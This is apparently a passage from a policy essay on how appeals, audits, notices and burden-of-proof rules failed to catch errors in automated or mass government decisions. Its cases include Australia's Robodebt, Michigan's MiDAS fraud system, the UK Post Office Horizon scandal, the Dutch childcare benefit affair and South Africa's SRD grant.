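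According to SBS News' *One in three robo-debts quashed on appeal*, the department replied that the 141 debts were less than 0.1 per cent of its completed reviews that found a debt. It added that people could give the tribunal new evidence, so a reversal did not necessarily reflect badly on the original decision.

If 141 is less than 0.1 per cent of the total, as the department said, then it had completed more than 141,000 reviews with a debt, and the 450 people who appealed were fewer than one in 300. The 0.1 per cent figure is reassuring only if everyone else's debt was correct. Siewert's figure of a third, on the other hand, may overstate the error rate across all debts, because people who go to a tribunal are not a random selection.

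New evidence may explain why Robodebt debts were reversed on appeal, but that would still be a fault in the scheme. Robodebt raised debts without obtaining payslips, so its decisions were bound to look worse whenever someone produced them. The same evidence was missing from many of the debts that nobody appealed.

SBS News reported that the government had admitted in 2017 to sending notices to 20,000 people who owed less than it had claimed, or nothing. That is over 140 times the number of debts the tribunal had set aside by the following March. Most corrections evidently happened at earlier stages, such as the informal reassessments, which produced no ruling. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

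The method may have been unsound even in the 265 cases where the tribunal left the debt unchanged. Tribunal members could only judge the evidence in front of them, and some debts rested on payslips by the time they reached a hearing. The model assumes that reviewers catch 90 per cent of wrong decisions, but nobody measured what share the real tribunal caught.

In the United States, appeals are far more common in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide government-funded health coverage, mainly to people aged 65 and over. Insurers often require a doctor to get approval before giving a treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) that insurers wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of these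 refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 81.7 per cent of the ones they reconsidered.

| | Robodebt, July 2016 to March 2018 | Medicare Advantage, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse decisions | more than 141,000 | 3.2 million |
| Appeal rate | less than 0.32% | 11.7% |
| Overturn rate | 36% | 81.7% |
| Overturned, as a share of all adverse decisions | about 0.1% | about 10% |

The comparison is rough because the Australian figures are for appeals to an independent tribunal, which people could reach only after an internal review, while the American figures are for first appeals to the insurer itself. A patient also has a doctor who knows the case, wants the treatment to go ahead and can file the appeal. Few people with a Robodebt had anyone like that, which may explain part of the gap in appeal rates.

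Even with this help, about 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged. The share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from around 10 per cent, if the unchallenged ones were all correct, to over 80 per cent, if they were as weak as the ones people appealed. Neither extreme is likely. Some reversals happened because a doctor supplied paperwork that was missing the first time, and doctors probably appeal their strongest cases. A range this wide is of little use to a regulator deciding whether insurers refuse too much care, and only reviewing a sample of the unchallenged refusals could narrow it.

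### The case for quality control instead

The American legal scholar Jerry Mashaw turned these weaknesses into a general objection in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974). He argued that lawyers were wrong to rely on hearings and appeals to make mass welfare programmes accurate, fair and prompt.

The first part of the argument is that most people who receive a wrong decision do nothing about it, and those who act are not typical, so the cases that reach a hearing are a poor guide to what goes wrong in a benefit office. Second, when an appeal succeeds, the claimant gets the money, but the official who made the mistake may never hear of it, and the office carries on as before. Third, claimants only challenge decisions that go against them, so payments to people who do not qualify never come up, and officials can avoid appeals by being generous. Finally, hearings take money and skilled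 staff that an agency could use to make better initial decisions.

Mashaw proposed instead that agencies manage quality as a factory might. They would regularly sample decisions, measure how many were wrong or late, trace the causes, and correct them through training or clearer rules. He argued that if the constitutional guarantee of due process is meant to protect claimants from wrong decisions, it should require agencies to have such a system, because it would protect far more people than hearings do.

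Mashaw is right about the error rate, which a random audit of 400 files estimates clearly better than any number of appeals in the model above. The audit would also find errors in a person's favour, including the Robodebts that averaging made too small.

The weak point of upfront review is that the agency measures its own quality. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader, Ames and colleagues, 2019) evaluated a quality-control programme at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits. For nearly 15 years, staff lawyers checked a random 5 per cent of the board's draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could fix it before the decision went out. Because the selection was random, the researchers could compare the checked drafts with the rest and attribute any difference to the checking. In nearly 600,000 cases,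 they found no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed to the courts or how often the courts reversed the board.

Internal records suggested an explanation. The programme also produced the board's official accuracy figure, and every error the reviewers called lowered it. The board therefore had an incentive to count few errors, and calling fewer errors meant that reviewers corrected fewer. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020), by the same researchers, takes up the wider debate and treats the programme as a warning against assuming that quality control will deliver what Mashaw hoped for.

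One failed programme does not show that internal checks cannot work. Reviewing a sample of decisions might have worked with a stricter standard, or with reviewers who did not answer to the board. But the result casts doubt on a simple contrast between slow, patchy appeals and efficient internal checks. An agency can design its own checks so that it passes them, but it has less control over a court, which veterans could reach by appealing.

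Political scientists draw a similar contrast in how legislatures supervise government agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz, in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), distinguished "police patrols" from "fire alarms". On a patrol, Congress looks for problems itself by examining a sample of an agency's work. With fire alarms, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to complain, and steps in when they do. They argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer alarms, because a patrol spends most of its time on things nobody minds and can still miss a violation that hurts someone, whereas a complaint comes from a person who cares about the problem.

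Their argument works best when the people affected are organised and know whom to call. An industry association that dislikes a new regulation has lawyers to complain for it, but a person whose benefit has just stopped may not have phone credit. When the people most likely to suffer from an error are also the least likely to report it, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

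The best reply to Mashaw is that complaints and inspections find different errors. Suppose, for example, that a rare fault affects 100 of the 100,000 decisions in the model. A random audit of 400 decisions has only a 33 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If each affected person has a 2 per cent chance of appealing, the chance of at least one appeal is 87 per cent, though someone must still recognise the fault when the appeal arrives.

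Appeals also find errors caused by facts missing from the file. An auditor who rereads the official's file will usually reach the same answer. Services Australia's staff rejected 27 per cent of recorded failures only after speaking to the person, and a check of the paperwork would not have revealed the medical conditions and family crises they heard about. Auditors can contact people too, but this costs much more per case. Appeals get the same information without that cost because people come forward themselves.

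Inspection is better than appeals at finding errors that the affected person cannot see or does not mind, such as a penalty period that runs too long or a debt that is too low. It is also better at finding systemic errors, in which one fault in a rule, dataset or model makes many decisions wrong in the same way, provided the inspector checks the rule itself. All 985 cancellations in the Targeted Compliance Framework had the same legal defect, and one file would have been enough for an auditor who compared the process with the statute to find it. Services Australia's checkers had plenty of files but lacked a reason to doubt that automatic cancellation was legal.

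Appeals and audits can also work together. An appeal can identify an error, and an audit can then estimate how many other people it may affect. In Robodebt's online system, 76 per cent of people had averaged debts by January 2017. If the department had followed up a single tribunal ruling against averaging by checking a random sample of 400 people from that system, it could have expected to find about 300 to whom the ruling might apply.

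## Notice, reasons and the burden of proof

To appeal, a person usually has to receive a letter or email from the organisation, learn from it what was decided and why, and then find evidence that the decision is wrong. In Michigan's unemployment system and in Robodebt, large numbers of people never completed these steps, and the agencies treated their silence as a reason to rule against them.

An adequate notice tells the person:

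- what the organisation has decided, including any amount owed and what will happen next
- which facts and which rule it relied on
- how to challenge the decision, and how to reach someone who can answer questions about it
- when the time for a challenge runs out, and whether a late one is possible

The facts and the rule have to be specific enough to check. In the earlier example of someone who worked for half the year and then claimed benefit, a bare demand for A$2,925 would give them little to check. They could see the mistake at once if a letter explained that the department had spread A$15,600 of pay evenly over 26 fortnights, and that benefit depends on what a person earns in each fortnight.

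A notice can also fail because the person never receives it. Under American constitutional law, whether notice was adequate depends mostly on the sender's effort. In a 2006 case about selling a house for unpaid tax, the US Supreme Court held that when a certified letter comes back undelivered, the state must take some reasonable further step, but need not search for a new address. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit applied these rules to Michigan in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Someone who never saw the letter can't appeal, however careful the sender was, so reasonable effort is a poor test of whether an appeal channel works, even if it may be a fair test of whether an official broke the law.

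### How Michigan's software found fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began running the state's unemployment benefits in October 2013. A fraud case usually started when a former employer objected to a claim, for instance by stating that the person had quit, or when the software found a mismatch between someone's benefits and their wages. The software had only quarterly wage totals, which it averaged over 13 weeks, much as Robodebt averaged annual pay.

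MiDAS then issued a questionnaire about "possible ineligibility or disqualification". The word "fraud" appeared nowhere in it. The first question was whether the person had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits. The second was why they believed they had been entitled to benefits, with eight answers to choose from. The second answer settled the case:

| Answer to the second question | Result |
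|---|---|
| I needed the money; someone else reported for me; someone else filed my claim | Fraud |
| I had not been paid yet; I reported net pay instead of gross; I did not understand how to report; I thought my employer reported for me | Overpayment by mistake |
| Other | Case left the automatic process |
| No reply in time | Fraud |

The form had no option for people to say they had been entitled to the money. Answering "no" to the first question made no difference, so a person could deny lying, tick "I needed the money" and still receive a fraud finding. People were invited to add a statement and evidence, but the software ignored both unless the person had also chosen "Other".

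People had 10 days to reply, or 14 if they dealt with the agency on paper, according to *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling in the same case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Judge Alice Batchelder, dissenting in part from the Sixth Circuit's ruling, read the form as allowing only 10 days from the mailing date, including delivery time. The US Department of Labor later found that most of the automatic fraud findings involved people who had not replied.

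CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company that worked on the project, had advised the agency to make the form clearer by mentioning fraud in the title, saying in bold that the employer's information pointed to an overpayment, and stating the sums at stake. The agency did none of this. The new questionnaire also dropped the old one's account of the facts behind the allegation and its warning that not replying would lead to a fraud finding.

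CSG recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed, but it did not generally side with claimants. It also proposed the averaging policy, urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud, and wanted the form to offer fewer answers that would clear people.

After a fraud finding, MiDAS generated three letters, sent in separate envelopes. Two had the same title and form number but different contents. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid. Another accused the person of intentionally misleading the agency, without explaining why it thought the error was intentional. The third demanded repayment, a penalty of up to four times the benefit and interest at 1 per cent a month. For Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, this came to $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380.

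The person then had 30 days to appeal. The letters did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason, which was what people who received their letters late most needed to know.

### Notices that people did not see

Cahoo had agreed to electronic notices. She stopped claiming in June 2013, the questionnaire reached her online account in May 2014, and the fraud finding followed a year later. Each time, the agency sent a general email asking her to check her account. She admitted deleting some of these emails and leaving letters in the account unread, because she was no longer claiming.

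She is partly to blame for this, since she had agreed to check the account. But nothing in the email indicated that anything was at stake, and the agency could have predicted that former claimants would ignore it. MiDAS searched up to six years of past claims, so many of the people it contacted had stopped dealing with the agency long before.

Michelle Davison had chosen to receive the agency's letters on paper. In October 2014 the agency posted her questionnaire to an address in Flint. It then posted a decision that she was ineligible, which came back undelivered in November. In late December she phoned to unlock her online account and gave a new address. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, but two weeks later it posted a fraud finding to the new address, based on her failure to answer the questionnaire. Davison testified that she never received that letter either, though she did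 not clearly remember when she had moved, and that she learned of the finding when the agency took her federal tax refund. She appealed late and won in May 2017.

In Khadija Cole's case, the agency decided that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. Identical weekly pay for three months strongly suggests averaging, but the notice did not explain this, so a reader would have had to work it out alone. Cole says she never saw the notice.

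Some of these people had been paid incorrectly. Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, conceded that she had reported the wrong wages but maintained that it was a mistake. She and Cole later admitted fraud in settlements with the agency while they were going through bankruptcy. They still had the same need to know what the agency accused them of before it decided their cases.

The failures affected many people besides the plaintiffs. According to Batchelder's dissent, the agency never sent many of the letters and did not follow up on thousands more that came back as undeliverable. The state's Auditor General found that staff left more than 90 per cent of calls to the number printed on the fraud notices unanswered. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that in April 2016 the auditor also called on the agency to explain better why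 it was accusing people.

The backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Even people who got a hearing might not get an explanation. Batchelder wrote that when a fraud case reached a judge, MiDAS was not accessible at the hearing and there was no paper file, so people arrived without knowing what they had to disprove.

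### What Michigan found when it looked again

Michigan's unemployment agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. It then re-examined every unappealed fraud finding from the MiDAS period. Its parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The percentages below are the unemployment agency's, except for the combined one, which is calculated from them.

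| How the agency first decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All unappealed cases | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Another 4,955 cases had been through an appeal, so about 93 per cent of the fraud findings went unappealed, and the agency could not support seven in ten of those. Michigan learned this by reviewing every file, as a random audit does with a sample.

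The lower reversal rate for cases that went to an investigator does not prove that the investigators prevented errors, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. Staff also used the same decision rules as the software, including the rule that no reply meant fraud, which may help explain why 44 per cent of their findings were also reversed.

Accounts of MiDAS often give a higher error rate, 93 per cent. Associated Press (2017) attributed it to a state review, citing Sander Levin, the congressman who had asked for the inquiry. Batchelder attributed it to the Auditor General, said it was based on 22,427 automatic decisions, and added that others had since questioned it. The 93 per cent figure probably describes the first batch of the re-examination, since the agency reviewed more than 20,000 computer-only cases in 2016. If so, the agency must have reversed about 75 per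 cent of the remaining 17,800 cases, because the overall rate was 85 per cent. The 85 per cent figure is better because it covers all the computer-only cases that nobody appealed.

The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The 85 per cent is therefore the share of fraud findings that the agency could not support, and the share of people who had been paid correctly was smaller. A fraud finding greatly increased what a person owed. Someone overpaid by mistake had to repay the benefit, but someone found to have committed fraud owed five times as much at the top penalty rate, plus interest.

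The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases where staff had played some part. In 72 per cent, the agency had averaged a quarter's wages, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. In 15 per cent, staff managed to reach the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5 per cent, the agency had received relevant information after making its decision but did not consider it until the review. In 5 per cent, there had been no overpayment.

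For the averaged cases, the agency now reversed the finding unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, which the agency said was often difficult to obtain. Some of these people may well have worked while receiving benefits, but the agency no longer expected them to prove they had not.

### How the courts ruled

The first lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, began in April 2015 and ended in a settlement. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency agreed to send fraud decisions by post as well as email, obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks, and rewrite its forms. The agency said it had already made many of these changes. Michigan also passed a law against finding fraud based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer.

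Cahoo and her fellow plaintiffs sued officials and contractors for damages, saying they had been denied due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the state takes someone's property. In December 2020 the district judge, David Lawson, let their claims against two of the contractors go ahead. The companies had argued that staff, not software, had decided most of the plaintiffs' cases. Lawson thought this didn't matter, because the agency's rules required a fraud finding for anyone who didn't reply, whether staff or software applied them.

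In *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan), Lawson also refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. He reasoned in part, in a passage Batchelder quoted, that the outcome would depend on whether each person had actually received notice. This is an obstacle in any case about bad notices, because each person has to show separately what did and did not arrive, even if thousands have the same complaint.

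By 2023 the appeal concerned two supervisors at the agency, and the Sixth Circuit ruled for them two to one. US officials have qualified immunity, so people cannot sue them for damages unless they broke a rule that earlier cases had clearly established. The majority did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional. It held that no earlier case had condemned anything similar, because the four remaining plaintiffs had lost no money until months or years after the notices and could use several levels of appeal in the meantime. It saw more merit in the complaint about returned mail, but nobody had produced evidence linking the supervisors to how the agency delivered its letters.

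Batchelder thought the harm was done when the agency declared someone guilty and imposed the penalty, so proper notice had to come before then. Before that point, the agency sent only a questionnaire that did not mention fraud, and she would have let a jury decide whether that was good enough. The majority agreed with much of her criticism of the system. It saw no sense in letting a computer program find fraud, which requires judging what someone intended.

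The majority's reasoning has a practical weakness. An appeal period can make up for a poor questionnaire only if people know it is running, and all four plaintiffs said they found out after it had ended.

The state itself had less protection. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four to three that claimants could seek damages from the state for a denial of due process under Michigan's constitution. At that stage the court assumed, without deciding, that the claimants' account was true. The state paid $20 million to settle a class action that autumn, according to Bridge Michigan.

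### Robodebt's letters

In Robodebt, too, officials designed letters in a way that made it harder to respond. Staff who had studied "behavioural insights" left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to reply online, according to the royal commission's overview in Tasmanian Times. Managers also told compliance officers to direct people to the website.

The department sent letters to whatever postal address or online government account it had on file. The debts went back years, so many former recipients had moved or no longer checked the account. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. The department could therefore expect that, once it automated the process, most people would not respond and it would calculate their debts by averaging. By January 2017, 76 per cent of online cases did have averaged debts.

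Some of that 76 per cent had replied. The letter asked people to confirm their employer's name and their earnings for a period, which was often the whole financial year. Many did so because the annual figure was right. They did not know that their case depended on the dates of the job, and nobody had warned them that the department would spread the figure over the period and raise a debt.

The debt notice that followed gave no explanation of the calculation, so people could not tell that the department had averaged their pay.

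Anyone who did work this out still needed payslips, some of them five years old, though the department had advised people to keep them for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and others were unhelpful. Some people did not want to ask an employer because they had left on bad terms or would have had to reveal that they had been on benefits.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence does not settle the matter. Under the earlier manual checks, an officer went to the employer when a mismatch was unresolved, whereas Robodebt decided it against the person. In 2018, when the ombudsman's office raised doubts about whether averaging was legal, the department replied that averaging was the best available evidence and was used only when someone had not taken the opportunity to provide information. But better evidence was unavailable largely because the department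 had stopped collecting it.

Australian law had not shifted the burden of proof in this way. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady over the exact period the employer reported. The department's authority to demand answers was also doubtful. Its letters used phrases such as "You need to tell us" but did not invoke any legal power that would have required a reply, and the commission found no sign that anyone had considered the point.

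The department could lawfully charge the 10 per cent "recovery fee" only if a person had failed to report a change in income, which required separate evidence. In later internal advice, the department assumed that an averaged debt showed such a failure. As in Michigan, an arithmetical assumption about when someone earned their wages became the basis for accusing them of misconduct.

The royal commission recommended that Services Australia make itself easy to deal with by telephone and in person as well as online, and take account of people who move often, lack technology or live in remote areas.

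### When the other side holds the evidence

Payslips existed outside the department, but the British sub-postmasters who used the Horizon accounting system had to dispute debts using records that belonged almost entirely to the Post Office, their opponent.

Sub-postmasters ran local post offices as independent contractors and balanced their accounts in Horizon. When a branch held less cash than the software calculated, the Post Office generally treated the gap as a debt. The standard contract made sub-postmasters liable for losses caused by their assistants or by their own negligence, carelessness or error, but not for a shortfall that existed only in the software. To show that a shortfall wasn't real, they needed to know what the software had done, but Fujitsu, which built and ran Horizon, held the full transaction logs and the records of known faults.

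Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, repeatedly phoned the Post Office for help with shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. In 2007 a High Court judge held that because Castleton had signed the branch accounts, he had to show that they were wrong. Castleton, who had no lawyer, lost the case, and the costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

In 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants, the High Court found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch records without the sub-postmaster knowing. Two years later the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall in an unreliable system as a real loss and leaving the accused to prove that no money was missing.

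A general rule of evidence made the sub-postmasters' position worse. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticised it as impractical. The repeal took effect while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

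The presumption has a sensible basis, because most computer records are accurate and courts would waste a great deal of time if someone had to prove the soundness of every till receipt. A defendant who produces evidence of a fault can still require the other side to prove that the system was reliable. But that evidence is usually in logs and error reports that only the other side can see. The rule therefore works tolerably well if both sides can examine the system, but not if one of them controls it.

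In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing the presumption in criminal cases. The presumption was still in force when the call closed that April.

### Answering questions and disproving a debt

Agencies have a reasonable argument for asking claimants to explain a mismatch. Claimants know when they worked, but an agency may not, and it cannot investigate every mismatch.

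The first part of the argument is about knowledge, but the outcome of a dispute over a debt usually depends on proof. Deanna Amato knew when she had stopped work, but her employer's payroll records held the proof, and the department had the legal power to demand them. Michigan's interim figures suggest the same division. Contact with the claimant produced the decisive information in 15 per cent of the reversals, while 72 per cent depended on weekly pay records that the agency had to get from employers. If a state agency struggles to get such records, a former employee probably will too.

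Limited staff time does not justify raising a debt. An agency that cannot investigate a mismatch can leave it alone, as Australia did with about 280,000 a year before Robodebt. Some overpayments then go unrecovered. The loss may be smaller than it looks, because the mismatches left alone are the weaker cases, and nobody knows how many of the debts recovered through Robodebt cost more to pursue than they were worth.

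Failure to answer a letter is weak evidence that a person has something to hide, though agencies might also argue otherwise. Suppose an agency writes to 1,000 people, half of whom owe money. If 60 per cent of each group fail to reply, 300 of the 600 silent people owe money, and the agency has learned nothing about who owes. If the rates are instead 70 per cent for people who owe money and 50 per cent for those who do not, 350 of the 600 silent people owe money, so the chance that any one of them does has risen only from 50 to 58 per cent. Silence also does not show how much people owe, or whether they meant to deceive anyone. In practice, many people in both countries did not reply because the letter had gone to an old address.

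Separating a duty to answer questions from a duty to disprove a debt would be fairer. An agency can reasonably require a reply if the law allows it, the question is clear and the agency has made sure the person received it. Under a duty to answer, someone in Amato's position could reply that she left her job in December. Her answer would count as evidence, and an agency that doubted it would have to ask the employer. Under a duty to disprove the debt, the same truthful answer would fail unless she could attach the payslips. Robodebt and MiDAS sent people what looked like a request for information and then held them to the stricter duty.

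A failure to answer can still have consequences, without the agency assuming what the person earned. The agency might send a reminder by another route, phone the person, or use its powers to obtain records elsewhere. It might also charge a modest penalty for not answering, if the law provides for one.

Sometimes the burden of proof should fall on the individual. A self-employed person who wants to deduct business expenses may be the only one with the receipts, and a tax agency can fairly refuse the deduction if they have none. But the agency should tell people at the start which records to keep and for how long, and not ask for them after that time.

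## Whether the reviewer can reach a different answer

An appeal can fail even when the person has received a clear notice and found the proof, because the reviewer cannot or will not change the first decision. Dutch parents who had to repay their childcare benefit could take the tax authority to court, but for eight years the country's highest administrative court accepted the rule that had put them in debt. South Africans can appeal to a tribunal if the state refuses them a monthly grant, but they are not allowed to submit new evidence.

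To find errors, a reviewer has to be able to:

- consider evidence that the original decision-maker did not have
- question the rule behind the decision, as well as how someone applied it
- depart from the first result
- order a change, and not merely suggest one

People usually judge a reviewer's independence by who appoints, pays and can dismiss them. This institutional independence mainly protects the freedom to disagree, and it can be fragile. The Australian government, for example, did not renew the appointment of a tribunal member who had rejected averaging. Reviewers also need independence of information, which means using different data or methods from the original decision-maker. Without it, they will tend to repeat the same mistakes however secure their jobs are. An AI model that reviewed another model's decision from the same file would tend to do the same.

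A reviewer can be independent of the agency, or able to gather evidence independently, without being both. Centrelink's review officers work for the agency, but they can phone the person affected and read their payslips. A judge who is independent of the agency but sees only its file may learn less about what happened.

### How a gap in the paperwork cost a full year's benefit

The Dutch state helps working parents pay for childcare. The tax authority's benefits office paid the money in advance, and parents covered part of the cost themselves. The office could later ask parents to prove what they had paid. If they could prove only some of it, the office demanded the whole advance back. The tax authority based this "all-or-nothing" approach on the Childcare Act (Van de Beeten and Van de Beeten, 2021).

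In this invented example, a year of childcare costs €12,000. The benefit covers €10,000 and the parent pays €2,000. The table compares the all-or-nothing method with a proportionate one, in which the benefit covers the same share of whatever costs the parent can prove.

| Costs the parent can prove | Repayment, all-or-nothing | Repayment, in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| €12,000 | €0 | €0 |
| €11,500 | €10,000 | €417 |
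| €6,000 | €10,000 | €5,000 |
| €0 | €10,000 | €10,000 |

The methods give the same result for parents with complete records and parents with none, but different results for everyone in between. The difference is greatest for parents who came closest to complying. A parent with €500 of missing receipts owed as much as someone who had never paid for childcare.

From 2013 the office used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and staff checked those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the office had unlawfully used nationality as a factor. The model did not calculate anyone's debt, but it made some parents more likely to face a check that was easy to fail, and the all-or-nothing rule made failing it ruinous.

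A parent who disagreed first had to file an objection, which the same office decided. In 2014 a fraud team investigating a childminding agency in Eindhoven had benefits stopped for several hundred families. The National Ombudsman reported on 232 of these families in 2017 and found that the office had taken far too long to decide their objections and had asked them for evidence without making clear what was missing. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the office, advised that it had treated the families wrongly and should compensate them. She had the facts and was willing to disagree, but she could not order a change, and her superiors did not act on her advice.

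### What the judges could see

The highest court for these cases, the judicial division of the Council of State (Raad van State), accepted the all-or-nothing approach from 2011 until October 2019. It later published a review of its own conduct, *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), based on its past rulings and on interviews with parents, lawyers, judges and the tax authority's representatives.

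The review describes a court that saw only part of each case. For each year, the benefits office made separate decisions on the advance, the final entitlement, the repayment and the collection of the debt, and parents had to challenge each one individually. The administrative courts could rule on whether a parent owed the money, but disputes over forced collection went to the civil courts. In their own review, the district courts wrote that most of their judges could not see what eventually happened to the families, for instance that in many cases the authority had ignored the minimum income that Dutch law protects from debt collectors.

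Many appeals never reached a ruling on the substance, because parents had trouble with requirements such as paying the court fee or setting out their grounds on time. Many parents also had no lawyer. They could get state-funded legal aid for a court case but not for the objection that came before it.

The judges also depended on the tax authority for documents. The law required it to hand over everything relevant to the case, but later investigations by others showed that it had held some papers back. According to the Raad van State, this had not come to light in the appeals it heard, although parents and lawyers did complain that documents they had sent in were missing from the file, and in some cases the court let them submit these again. The risk profiles, the use of nationality and an internal blacklist did not come to light in those appeals either, because parents did not know about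 them and so had not raised them.

These limits explain why the court missed the discrimination, but they explain much less of why it accepted the all-or-nothing approach. The decision under appeal was to reclaim a year's benefit over a few missing receipts, and a judge could see that without knowing about the risk model or what the debt collectors did later.

### Why the court took eight years to change course

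The Childcare Act required parents to do certain things, such as paying their own share of the costs, but did not specify what should happen if they fell short. The judges therefore had to choose an interpretation, and they accepted the strict one the tax authority was already using.

The court explained in its review that a single strict reading had served legal unity and equal treatment and made the law predictable. It now thought that reading was appropriate for parents who could account for none of the money, but not for those who could account for part of it. The court had taken what it called half measures and had not followed through. It concluded that it could and should have changed course earlier, and apologised to the parents for failing to give them the legal protection they were entitled to expect.

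The court already had the powers it needed. Dutch administrative judges may investigate facts themselves, and they must supply legal arguments that a person without a lawyer has failed to make. They also examine fines closely and can replace the agency's judgment with their own. Repaying €10,000 over a €500 gap has much the same effect as a fine, but under the rule, the whole sum counted as money the parent had never been entitled to.

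From about 2015, the same court had reviewed government decisions more closely in other fields, including gas extraction, nitrogen pollution and the closure of people's homes. The judges acknowledged that they did not extend this closer review to the all-or-nothing cases until 2019, and called that regrettable. They traced part of the problem to how the court worked internally. Among other things, they recommended making more room for dissent, especially when an established line of rulings leads to a result that feels unjust.

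On 23 October 2019, in two rulings on individual appeals, the court changed its interpretation of the Act to require that repayment be in proportion to what the parent had failed to show. The tax publisher Nextens reported that this affected hundreds of cases still before the courts. Aarrass, Eleveld and colleagues, in *De ontwikkeling van het evenredigheidsbeginsel in Nederland sinds de toeslagenaffaire*, credit the rulings with returning proportionality to the centre of Dutch debates about how the state should treat citizens.

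A parliamentary committee harshly criticised the court in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"). It found that the law did not necessarily require such rigid application of the rules. It also thought the judges had reasoned away general principles of good administration that should have been a "protective blanket for people in need". The government resigned the following month. Van Ettekoven (2021), who chaired the court's judicial division, replied that it was decidedly unusual for a parliamentary committee to judge the highest administrative court on points of law. By November 2021, his court had conceded that the criticism of the all-or-nothing approach was sound.

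A second parliamentary inquiry examined Dutch fraud policy more widely and published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), in February 2024. It blamed parliament, the government and the courts, and warned that the same thing could happen again. Parliament certainly shared the blame, because it had passed an Act that failed to specify the consequences, and many of its members had pressed for years for tougher action against benefit fraud.

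### An appeal that repeats the same check

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 as emergency pandemic aid. It now pays R370 a month (about US$23) to roughly 8 million adults, according to Damons (2026) in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. Legal scholar Mark Gaffley writes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that it was the country's first large social grant to run entirely online.

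To qualify, a person must have less than R624 a month in income or financial support. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) tests this automatically every month. It looks for the applicant in government databases covering tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and identity records, and has banks check how much money came into the applicant's account. Daily Maverick (2026) reported that six banks have contracts to run the account checks until the end of July 2027.

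Both checks produce errors. The government's lawyers accepted in court that the databases are unreliable, because people stay on them after they stop studying or claiming unemployment insurance. The bank check adds up all the deposits in a month, whatever they were for. SASSA first used it in August 2020, when it turned down about 1.9 million people who had been receiving the grant. SASSA then agreed to reconsider the method, but bank checks later returned and became part of the regulations.

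Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, surveyed poor adults who had gone without the grant in at least one of three months. Those who had failed the bank check described 230 deposits. Only 31, or 13 per cent, were clearly pay for work, while 51 were money the person was holding for someone else. In one case, the respondent's mother sewed clothes for members of her church and had them pay into the respondent's account. The researchers work for the Institute for Economic Justice, which has taken the government to court over the grant, and they relied on what people told them. But even if every respondent had exaggerated, the bank check would still treat money held for someone else as income, because it cannot establish what a payment was for.

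A refused applicant has 90 days to appeal online to the Independent Tribunal, whose members the social development minister appoints. Under the regulations, the applicant "may not submit any evidence or information" that SASSA did not have when they applied. The application form has nowhere to add supporting documents, so this rule excludes nearly all the evidence an applicant could offer. Applicants usually learn which fact mattered when SASSA refuses them, and by then it is too late to explain it.

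According to Howson and colleagues, an appeal consists only of repeating the same bank and database checks. Of the survey respondents who had applied, 84 per cent had appealed at least once and 5.3 per cent had won an appeal.

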